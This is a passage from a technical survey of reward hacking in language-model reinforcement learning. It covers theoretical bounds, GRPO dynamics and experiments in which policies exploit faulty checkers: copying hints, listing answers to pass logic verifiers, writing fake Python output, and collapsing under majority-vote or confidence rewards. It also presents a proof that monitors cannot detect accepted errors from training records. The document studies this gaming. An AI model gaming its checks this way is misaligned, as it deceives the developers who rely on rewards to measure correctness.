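Average error is another way to judge a reward passively. In the example, an ideal reward would give 0.8 to right answers and 0.2 to all wrong ones. The actual reward differs from it only on the polished answers, by 0.8. Its root-mean-square error under the starting policy is $0.8\sqrt{0.001}$, or 0.025, which is small on a scale from 0.2 to 1. At λ = 40, however, the ideal reward would make nearly every answer right, while the actual one makes 12% right. The regret, which is the correctness lost by training on the imperfect reward, is therefore 88 percentage points.

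Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two quantities. Let $\pi_{r,\lambda}$ and $\pi_{s,\lambda}$ be the policies that result from reweighting with two rewards r and s, both between −B and B. In the notation used here,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r,\lambda}}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{s,\lambda}}[c]\big| \;\le\; \lambda\, e^{2B\lambda}\,\sigma_c\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0\big[(r-s)^2\big]}.$$

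At any fixed pressure, a small enough error guarantees a small loss, but the factor multiplying the error grows exponentially with λ. In the example, subtracting 0.6 from every reward leaves the policies unchanged and makes B = 0.4. Even so, once λ passes about 3.8, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible change in correctness. The actual loss at that point is 0.4 percentage points.

The paper describes the gap between ideal and proxy training as growing exponentially with the reward error and with the inverse of the penalty. This is true of the worst-case bound and the weights on individual answers, but the loss in correctness levels off. The bound is therefore most useful for light training with bounded rewards. Under stronger optimisation, it can't distinguish a reward that is about to fail from one that will keep working.

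### What a limit on divergence guarantees

If a class of wrong answers starts with probability q, a limit K on the KL divergence restricts its later probability p to values satisfying

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K.$$

The corresponding rule for the chi-squared divergence is $(p-q)^2 \le q(1-q)\,\chi^2$. The table applies both rules with limits just loose enough to allow the λ = 10 policy from the example, which is 98% correct.

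| Starting share of the class | Highest share with KL ≤ 0.91 | Highest share with χ² ≤ 1.72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 66% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 4.2% |
| 0.0001% | 8.7% | 0.13% |

Both limits guarantee that a rare class can't take over, whatever the reward or the algorithm. The guarantee is considerably weaker under the KL limit, because making an answer a million times more likely adds only about 14 to the logarithm. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence for this reason. In their language-model experiment, training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between random seeds under KL. The researchers also chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually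 can't do.

Neither limit protects much against errors that are already common. A class of errors that starts at 10% of answers can reach about half under limits that only just allow the useful improvement. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small policy change can concentrate on a nearby exploit, while a large one can go in a direction where the scorer is accurate. Distance alone therefore doesn't rank policies by risk. In practice, developers also average the KL over prompts, and an average of 0.91 over 100 prompts would allow a divergence of 91 on one prompt if the policy didn't change on the others.

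The guarantee for rare answers also doesn't limit how highly they can score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a high score falls more slowly than exponentially as the score rises. Suppose an answer with a probability of one in 100 million scores 10,000. Raising its probability to one in 1,000 adds about 10 to the expected reward for a KL of only about 0.01, and leaves the quality of the other 99.9% of answers unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, these policies may be no better than the base model. The proof doesn't show that training will find them.

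The paper also proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually produces arbitrarily good policies. Neither theorem fits most verifiable rewards. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, which rules out the catastrophe. The positive result doesn't carry over either, because correctness has an upper limit and errors are rarely independent of it. In the three-answer example, they depend on correctness because only wrong answers get undeserved scores.

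Some high-scoring answers are too improbable to matter under a KL limit. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that a learned scorer would rate highly. The best one they found was so unlikely under the language model that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising average reward by less than 0.03.

### Training doesn't follow the reweighted policy exactly

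Reweighting describes the best policy for a given penalty, but real algorithms may not reach it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several algorithms with this optimum on summarisation and safety tasks. GRPO and another common algorithm, PPO, earned substantially less reward than the optimum at every KL divergence tested. Best-of-n selection came close to the optimum.

Rare answers are where the difference matters most. Under reweighting, an answer's growth depends on its reward but not on how common it is. Policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, works from the answers it samples, so common answers influence it more. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified version with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each answer y has its own parameter $\theta_y$, which changes at the rate

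$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

If we treat each kind of answer in the example as a single answer, the parameter for right answers initially rises about 257 times as fast as the parameter for polished answers. Under reweighting, however, polished answers gain weight faster than right answers from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward is wrong only on sufficiently improbable answers, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. They call such errors benign. The guarantee covers a very short period because the maximum probability it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially with training time. In the example, the two policies are guaranteed to stay within 10 percentage points of each other only until t = 0.55, when correctness has risen from 40% to about 44%. After that the theorem doesn't apply,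 although the polished answers may stay rare for much longer.

GRPO's normalisation can remove some of this protection. Late in training, a group of 16 might contain 15 right answers scoring 0.8 and one polished answer scoring 1.0. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives the polished answer an advantage of +3.87, the same as if the others had scored zero. The reweighting model is therefore better for showing that a collapse is possible than for predicting when it will happen.

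## Fixed checkers with errors that training can amplify

A pass-or-fail checker gives every answer it accepts the same reward, so ideal reweighting doesn't change the ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted for a prompt. Real training can change that ratio even when the checker stays fixed.

Training can amplify errors that depend on the content of the prompt and the answer, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls systematic errors. For example, a checker that reads only the last two digits of a number always accepts a wrong number if those digits are correct, and training can teach the policy to produce such numbers. The checker's false positive rate then rises because the policy has changed. Training can't amplify random errors this way, because every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, so the policy can't learn to produce ones that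 pass more often.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

As before, p is the share of answers the checker accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer, the share of answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

Suppose training raises the average reward, p, from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Correctness falls from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 even though the reward has risen, and accepted errors grow from 5% of all answers to 40%. Correctness would have risen if q had stayed below about 0.44.

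At any moment, correctness changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The first term is the gain from accepting more answers, and the second is the loss from a worse mix of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues study training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. They prove that this training produces reward hacking if and only if the second term exceeds the first at some moment. Reward must be rising at that moment, because correctness changes only when the policy does, and the policy moves only in the direction that increases reward.

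They also work out when q grows. Call the right answers G, the accepted errors H and the rejected answers N, and let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the three groups. Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes its group more likely. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\Big].$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The first term can have either sign. If right answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors sound more confident still, then training that favours right answers over rejected ones will favour the errors even more, and the term is positive. If accepted errors sound less confident than right answers,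 the same training works against them.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small artificial policy with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. The checker accepted two-thirds of answers at the start. Their settings determine the initial values of J and of the bracket below.

| Initial q | Initial J | Initial value of the bracket | Correctness as reward rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.6 | Rises throughout |
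| 0.3 | 0.63 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.0 | Falls from the start |

In the middle run, accepted errors gain share from the beginning, but acceptance at first grows fast enough to make up for it.

Another test kept q at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected answers. With one set of features, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall. With a second set it began to fall later, and with a third it kept rising until the end of the recorded data. J was 0.63 at the start of all three runs, so an audit of error rates could not have distinguished them.

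The sign of J doesn't show whether training with this kind of checker will improve accuracy, because the rule that accuracy rises whenever J is positive assumes random errors. If a checker accepts every right answer, J is 1 minus the false positive rate and can't be negative, so by that rule training would improve accuracy with every such checker.

### From 30% correct to 2%

The same paper includes a run with a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gives six digits and a table that maps each digit to a pair of digits, so the correct answer has 12 digits. The checker tests only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are correct but that has at least one error before them, so a model can pass by copying it.

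Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, with 320 rollouts in total.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted (p) | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong (q) | 56.2% | 97.8% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |

These are averages over five random seeds, and the results moved in the same direction for all five. With a second mixture of demonstrations, correctness similarly fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. J was about 0.44 at the start.

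This is strong evidence that training can very quickly amplify an error that the checker accepts, but it doesn't show that training would have discovered the error, because the team had put the hint in the prompt and taught the model to copy it.

### Why training departs from the ideal solution

The ideal reweighted policy would have behaved differently, because it keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two accepted answers to a prompt fixed. If q had stayed at 56.2% in the digit task, about 44% of answers would have been correct at an acceptance rate of 99.4%.

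One reason for the difference is that the run had no KL penalty. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that without one, every policy that gives only accepted answers earns the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among them. Which of these policies results therefore depends on the path that training takes.

That path favours answers that are already common. For two accepted answers, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in their log-ratio from one update:

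$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big),$$

where η is the learning rate, K the number of rollouts and $A^{+}$ the advantage of an accepted rollout. The more likely answer turns up in more rollouts, so training reinforces it more often. The paper is about losing variety among right answers, but the reward treats accepted errors in the same way, so the same calculation applies to them.

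Suppose 30% of answers to a prompt are errors that the checker accepts, 20% are right and 50% are rejected, and each kind has its own parameter. Ideal reweighting would keep the ratio of accepted errors to right answers at 1.5, but gradient training increases it. At first, both kinds become more common as rejected answers become rarer. Once few rejected answers remain, accepted errors can grow only by replacing right answers. If accepted errors had started at 20% and right answers at 30%, the ratio would have fallen instead.

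Language models share parameters across answers, which can make things worse. Copying a hint works on every prompt, while the right digits change each time, so updates from many prompts can add up to a general tendency to copy.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the original ratio. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simple policy with one parameter per answer, that if training with the penalty converges, equally rewarded answers keep their starting proportions. But training usually stops well before convergence, and a weak penalty has only a small effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls using the penalty to choose among accepted answers "more fragile than it appears".

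The guarantee before convergence is also loose. Moya and colleagues show that exact gradient training with penalty weight β keeps the KL divergence below the rise in acceptance divided by β. The share of accepted errors can then change by at most the square root of half that divergence. For the digit task with β = 0.1, this limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it does not rule out any possible change in that share.

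### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

As noted earlier, no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The proof compares two runs that differ only in whether some accepted answers are wrong. With the same random choices, their rollouts, rewards and updates are identical at every step, so a monitor must raise an alarm in both or in neither.

Even if a monitor knows that some accepted answers are wrong, it can't tell from the training record which ones. Any correctness rule that makes some accepted answers right and others wrong has a counterpart that reverses its verdict on every accepted answer. The training record is the same under both rules, so any label the monitor gives an accepted answer is wrong under one of them.

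The same reversal limits attempts to fix training. An adjustment that reduces accepted errors under one rule reduces right answers under the other, so no adjustment based only on the record, including a KL penalty, is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing right answers.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible rule of correctness. A developer who knows that copying the hint is wrong can search the rollouts for copies. Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits that label some accepted answers, and they use those labels to correct the updates.

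### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared many planted errors, whereas the digit task had only one. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the exact answer. They added one error pattern at a time to a perfect checker, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with four rollouts per prompt.

The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems, with one sampled answer counted at a time.

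| Error added to the checker | Result | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Normal learning | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
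| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Untrained model | – | 20.6% | 16.2% |

"Delay" means that training is slower but ends near the accuracy of the clean run. The label fits poorly for OLMo3-7B with half of its right answers rejected at random, because that run finished 13.5 points below the clean one.

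Systematic rejections did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. A checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly everything by about step 50. Rewards were then equal within almost every group, and learning stopped. The two trigger words had different effects because the policy mostly kept calculating properly when it added "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote Python-like code and then made up the output.

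To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would have had under a perfect checker. They call this the conditional advantage. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of these show the pattern:

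| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

With the first phrase, the policy learned to repeat the prompt and never gave an answer. The checker's J was at least 0.84 at the start of that run, because no more than about 16% of wrong answers could have contained the phrase. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.50, yet the policy trained on it reached 87.4%.

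The second phrase faded even though the checker always rewarded it. This fits the calculation by Lochab and colleagues, since right answers were about three times as common as the phrase at the start. But all the phrases appeared in at least 5% of answers, so the experiment didn't test errors rare enough for an ordinary audit to miss.

A checker with a lower error rate could do more harm. When the checker accepted close answers only above or only below the true value, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

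The error also did less damage when it was less consistent. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy never exploited the word and learned almost normally, probably because solving the problem became a more reliable way to earn the reward than using the word.

The same checker can also harm one policy but not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the checker error involving that word had no effect. But accepting approximate answers made this model's accuracy collapse at most of the tolerances tested, while it only caused a plateau in the base models. Repeats with three seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model gave the same broad pattern as the main experiments.

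### Passing without learning the rule

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors, whereas *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a weakness in an existing way of checking logic problems. Each problem describes some trains and specifies which ones go east. The model must write a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the problem and accepts it if every train gets the right label.

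A model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". Some responses disguise the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". To catch both kinds, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and apply the same rule again. Renaming breaks any answer that relies on the old names but doesn't affect a real rule, such as one about red cars.

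Two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO were trained for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the renaming check. In the run rewarded by the original check, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run rewarded by the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

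Acceptance kept rising after step 250, but nearly all of the increase came from errors the checker accepted. Correctness stalled but did not clearly fall, so this is closer to a plateau than to reward hacking as defined earlier. There was only one run with each checker, but the checker is a convincing cause because the gap was large and did not appear in the second run.

The paper's evidence from finished models is weaker. On 1,000 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only the original check, while eight models without this kind of reinforcement learning gave none. But Helff and colleagues had to infer how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models with such training also gave none. A more useful comparison is between Olmo 3 32B, which gave no such answers, and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning and gave 13.

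### Leaky test suites that did little damage

Ordinary unit tests also accept the same wrong programs every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training makes such programs more common, and set the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

The study used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+ extends it with about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 tasks, with the same seeds and settings. Zhang rewarded one group for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added tests. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other model families.

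With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the average training reward was 8.37 points higher under the original tests. But on 292 held-out tasks scored with the added tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind. The 90% interval for this gap ran from −0.42 to +0.74 points, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

Accepted errors, counted as programs that passed the original tests and failed the added ones, did not become a larger share of rewarded rollouts in any family:

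| Model | Accepted errors over 400 steps | Share confirmed as wrong code | Separate 800-step runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Flat, from 14.5% to 15.2% | 48% | Not done |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Slight decline | 45% | No growth |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Flat | 63% | No growth detected |

The Llama result at 800 steps is weak because the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. The third column matters because the added tests are also sometimes wrong, and in many of the other cases they rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs.

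In 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program the checker passed was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to errors. But the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and training did not make the policy converge on one of them. In the largest recurring case, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs.

The distribution of these errors across tasks probably limited their growth. On tasks where every passing program sampled before training failed the added tests, only 15% of groups with mixed rewards contained a correct program, compared with 99% on tasks where none failed them. Most tasks therefore had either few wrong programs that passed or few correct ones for them to replace. No single trick worked across tasks either, whereas copying the hint did in the digit experiment. Gupta and Joshi draw the same distinction in their survey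 between errors that a policy can learn to trigger, which lead to plateaus or collapse, and errors tied to particular inputs, which erode accuracy gradually or stay bounded.

Another possible explanation is that Zhang's experiment produced little learning. Held-out accuracy on MBPP rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, whereas the arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues went from about 20% to around 90% with a clean checker. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a sizeable part of such a small gain. Short training isn't necessarily safe, since 320 rollouts ruined the policy in the digit task.

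The logic problems are the best reason not to extend Zhang's result to longer training or larger models. For about 250 steps, the run with the weak checker looked as good as the one with the better checker. Then the policy began listing the answers, a trick that worked on every problem, and the gap kept growing. A flat error rate is therefore more reassuring when the accepted errors are unrelated than when a single behaviour could produce them on any prompt.

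## Rewards computed from the model's own confidence or votes

Unlike a fixed checker, an intrinsic reward may score the same answer differently as training proceeds, because its scores depend on the policy being trained. Developers use intrinsic rewards when they have no answer key, so they often lack the labels needed to check whether the reward still tracks correctness.

### How the scores are computed

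The majority-vote reward is the one TTRL uses. For a prompt x with a group of rollouts Y, it is

$$r_{\text{maj}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{ans}(y) = \text{maj}(Y)\big],$$

where ans(y) is the final answer in rollout y and maj(Y) is the most common final answer in the group.

Other intrinsic rewards use the policy's confidence in each token. Write $\pi_t$ for the probabilities the policy gives to every possible token at position t of a response with |y| tokens, and U for the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Self-certainty is the average divergence of $\pi_t$ from uniform, and the token-entropy reward is the average entropy with its sign reversed:

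$$r_{\text{SC}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t), \qquad r_{\text{H}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_v \pi_t(v)\log \pi_t(v).$$

Both formulas reward concentrated distributions, but they can rank the same two distributions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, suppose one distribution gives 97% to a single token and 1% to each of the others, while a second splits almost all the probability evenly between two tokens and leaves 0.01% for each of the other two. The token-entropy reward is higher for the first (−0.17 against −0.70). Self-certainty is higher for the second (3.57 against 2.08), because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally and so depends heavily on how little probability the policy gives to unlikely tokens.

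Two more rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens the policy generated. The trajectory-entropy reward is the average log-probability of these tokens, and the probability reward is the product of their probabilities.

### The same response can earn a different score later

Suppose a majority-vote reward gives 1 to each rollout that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. If five of eight rollouts end in 408, the right answer, and three end in 398, every right rollout earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, so AUROC is 1. If later training shifts the split to three and five, the rewards reverse and AUROC is 0. The same response ending in 408 would score 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, although the scoring code is unchanged.

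Scores can change even when the policy doesn't, because the vote depends on which answers are sampled. If the policy gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a majority vote over nine samples picks the wrong answer about 27% of the time.

Optimising a fixed reward changes only the probabilities of the answers, but optimising an intrinsic reward $r_\theta$ can also change their scores. The slope of correctness at any moment is $\text{Cov}_\theta(r_\theta, c)$, which depends on the current parameters θ through both the probabilities and the scores. A passive audit therefore measures agreement only for the initial reward, and predicting later correctness also requires a theory of how the scores will change.

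### A vote is perfect on some prompts and worse than chance on others

Consider a group that contains both right and wrong answers. If the most common answer is right, the vote rewards every right rollout and no wrong one, so AUROC is 1. If a wrong answer is most common, every right rollout earns 0. Let $p_m$ be the share of rollouts with the winning wrong answer and $p_t$ the share that are right. Then

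$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_m}{1-p_t}\right),$$

which is always below 0.5.

Averaging AUROC over prompts hides this split. For example, the vote might be right on one prompt, while on another, five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, two are right and one gives a different wrong answer. The AUROCs are then 1 and 0.08, and their mean is 0.54.

The average AUROC also leaves out the worst prompts. As the policy settles on a wrong answer, right answers disappear from the group and its AUROC becomes undefined. Every rollout then earns a reward of 1, so the group provides no training signal and the reward can't correct the mistake.

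Reward accuracy still includes such prompts, but it also needs careful interpretation. It is 1 when the vote is right and $1 - p_m - p_t$ when the vote is wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 40% of prompts, and on the rest $p_m$ is 0.3 and $p_t$ is 0.1. Reward accuracy is then 76%. If the policy becomes completely consistent without changing any votes, reward accuracy falls to 40%. It falls because the policy no longer produces scattered wrong answers, which had received correct "lucky" rewards by disagreeing with a wrong vote.

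### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* gives a theory of how the majority-vote reward changes on one prompt. Let $p_k$ be the policy's total probability of giving the majority answer after k updates. With a drift penalty of weight β, the best policy for the current vote multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. One real update covers only a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance to it:

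$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\,(p_k^* - p_k), \qquad p_k^* = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

If β is 0.5 and the model starts out giving the majority answer 40% of the time, the best policy would give it 83% of the time. An update that moves a tenth of the way there raises that share to 44%.

The theorem concludes that $p_k$ approaches 1, so the policy ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. It rests on two assumptions:

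- The majority answer never changes.
- Every update makes progress. The theorem's statement asks only that $p_k$ keep rising, but a rising sequence can level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that $\eta_k$ never falls below some positive minimum.

The stated convergence rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$, also depends on every update reaching the best policy. In the example, the total probability of the other answers would then eventually shrink by 86% per update. If each update covered only a tenth of the distance, it would shrink by about 9%.

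This calculation measures the penalty from the current policy, so the reference point moves with every update. If the penalty were measured from the original model, the majority answer in the example would rise no higher than 83%.

The theorem doesn't refer to correctness, so sharpening helps if the initial majority answer is right and entrenches the error if it is wrong. The paper gives only a proof sketch for the other intrinsic rewards, and it says self-certainty needs a separate analysis because a more probable response doesn't always have higher self-certainty.

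To test the assumptions, the researchers trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts each. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. The main experiments use only eight rollouts, which makes the vote far less stable. An answer with a probability of 6.6%, the lowest of the four starting values, would be missing from 58% of groups of eight.

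Training on several problems together can also change the majority answer. After TTRL training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 68.1% correctly, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the untrained model. If training had only made the model converge on its initial majority answer to each problem, accuracy would have ended near 50.8%. The difference is about five problems, so right answers must have replaced some wrong majority answers.

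### Early gains, then collapse

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with no drift penalty. On three competition benchmarks, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat a run trained on true answers. Its accuracy then fell, as described earlier, and its reward accuracy fell at the same time.

They varied the settings to see whether better tuning would prevent the fall:

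| Change to majority-vote training | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer rollouts per prompt | Stable for one pass through the data |
| Many small updates on each batch of rollouts | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Drift penalty of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |
| Most stable settings combined | Collapse near 1,000 steps, or about four passes |

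Training collapsed sooner with more rollouts, even though they make the vote a better estimate of the policy's most common answer. A less noisy vote reinforces that answer more consistently, whether or not it is right. The run with many small updates, however, failed because most of its updates used votes from an older version of the policy.

Five intrinsic rewards failed in different ways on the same data. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass over the data. The probability reward led to very short responses, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. The two entropy rewards avoid this length penalty by averaging over tokens. But repeated text scores well under them because it is easy to predict, so the policy padded its responses with repetition.

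In another experiment, the researchers trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems with the trajectory-entropy reward. They checked the model's default answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In 22 runs, that answer stayed right or wrong while confidence grew. Two runs went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the default answer was wrong at first but the highest-scoring rollout was usually right, so top-1 accuracy predicted the result of training better than the default answer did.

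### Why more problems can be worse

Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. The researchers trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. The contrast between 32 and 512 held for all three random seeds. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another competition, was also stable, and accuracy rose on both those problems and AIME 2024. Even training on 32 problems whose votes were almost all wrong caused no collapse, and accuracy on other problems rose.

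The paper attributes the difference to small datasets changing the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Both values are small, so a twofold difference doesn't obviously explain why one run is safe and the other fails.

Nor does the sharpening theorem, which treats each prompt alone. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the cause is parameters shared between problems. In the model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. The shared part could be a preference for certain numbers or for short answers. Average training then follows

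$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle,$$

where F is the push that a vote gives towards a problem's current majority and ⟨F⟩ is its average over problems. With three rollouts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +.

If half the problems favour each answer, the average push is zero. Sampling noise upsets this balance slightly. A small shared shift towards + strengthens the push from undecided problems that favour + and weakens the push from those that favour −, so the shift grows. It stops growing once the favoured answers have a probability above about 79%. Each problem gets only 1/N of the training, so with more problems they all stay undecided for longer and the shared shift has more time to grow. Ding estimates that every problem ends with the same answer once N is larger than about

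$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln F^* - \ln F(a)}.$$

Here δ is the size of the initial disturbance, a is the starting log-odds of the favoured answers, and F* is the largest possible value of F. With δ = 0.01, a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, this threshold is about 900 problems. Doubling λ cuts it to about 220.

Simulations matched these predictions. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. But when the theory was used to forecast individual Transformer runs from the network's initial state, its forecasts were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

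One result from the language-model experiments also suggests that sharpening each problem separately isn't the full explanation. The researchers collected votes on 1,024 prompts once, froze those rewards, and made 1,024 updates. The vote reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero. Sharpening each problem towards its own first majority should have preserved correct answers where that majority was right. Since the rewards were frozen, a changing reward can't have been the cause either. But this was an extreme test, with nearly all updates based on old rollouts.

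### What the Model Collapse Step measures

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also puts the collapse to use. Its Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority-vote training. The idea is that a model which lasts longer will gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The conference version gives the values for seven models, with gains measured on AIME 2024:

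| Model | Collapse step | Gain from training on true answers | Pass@256 minus pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 points | 6.67 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

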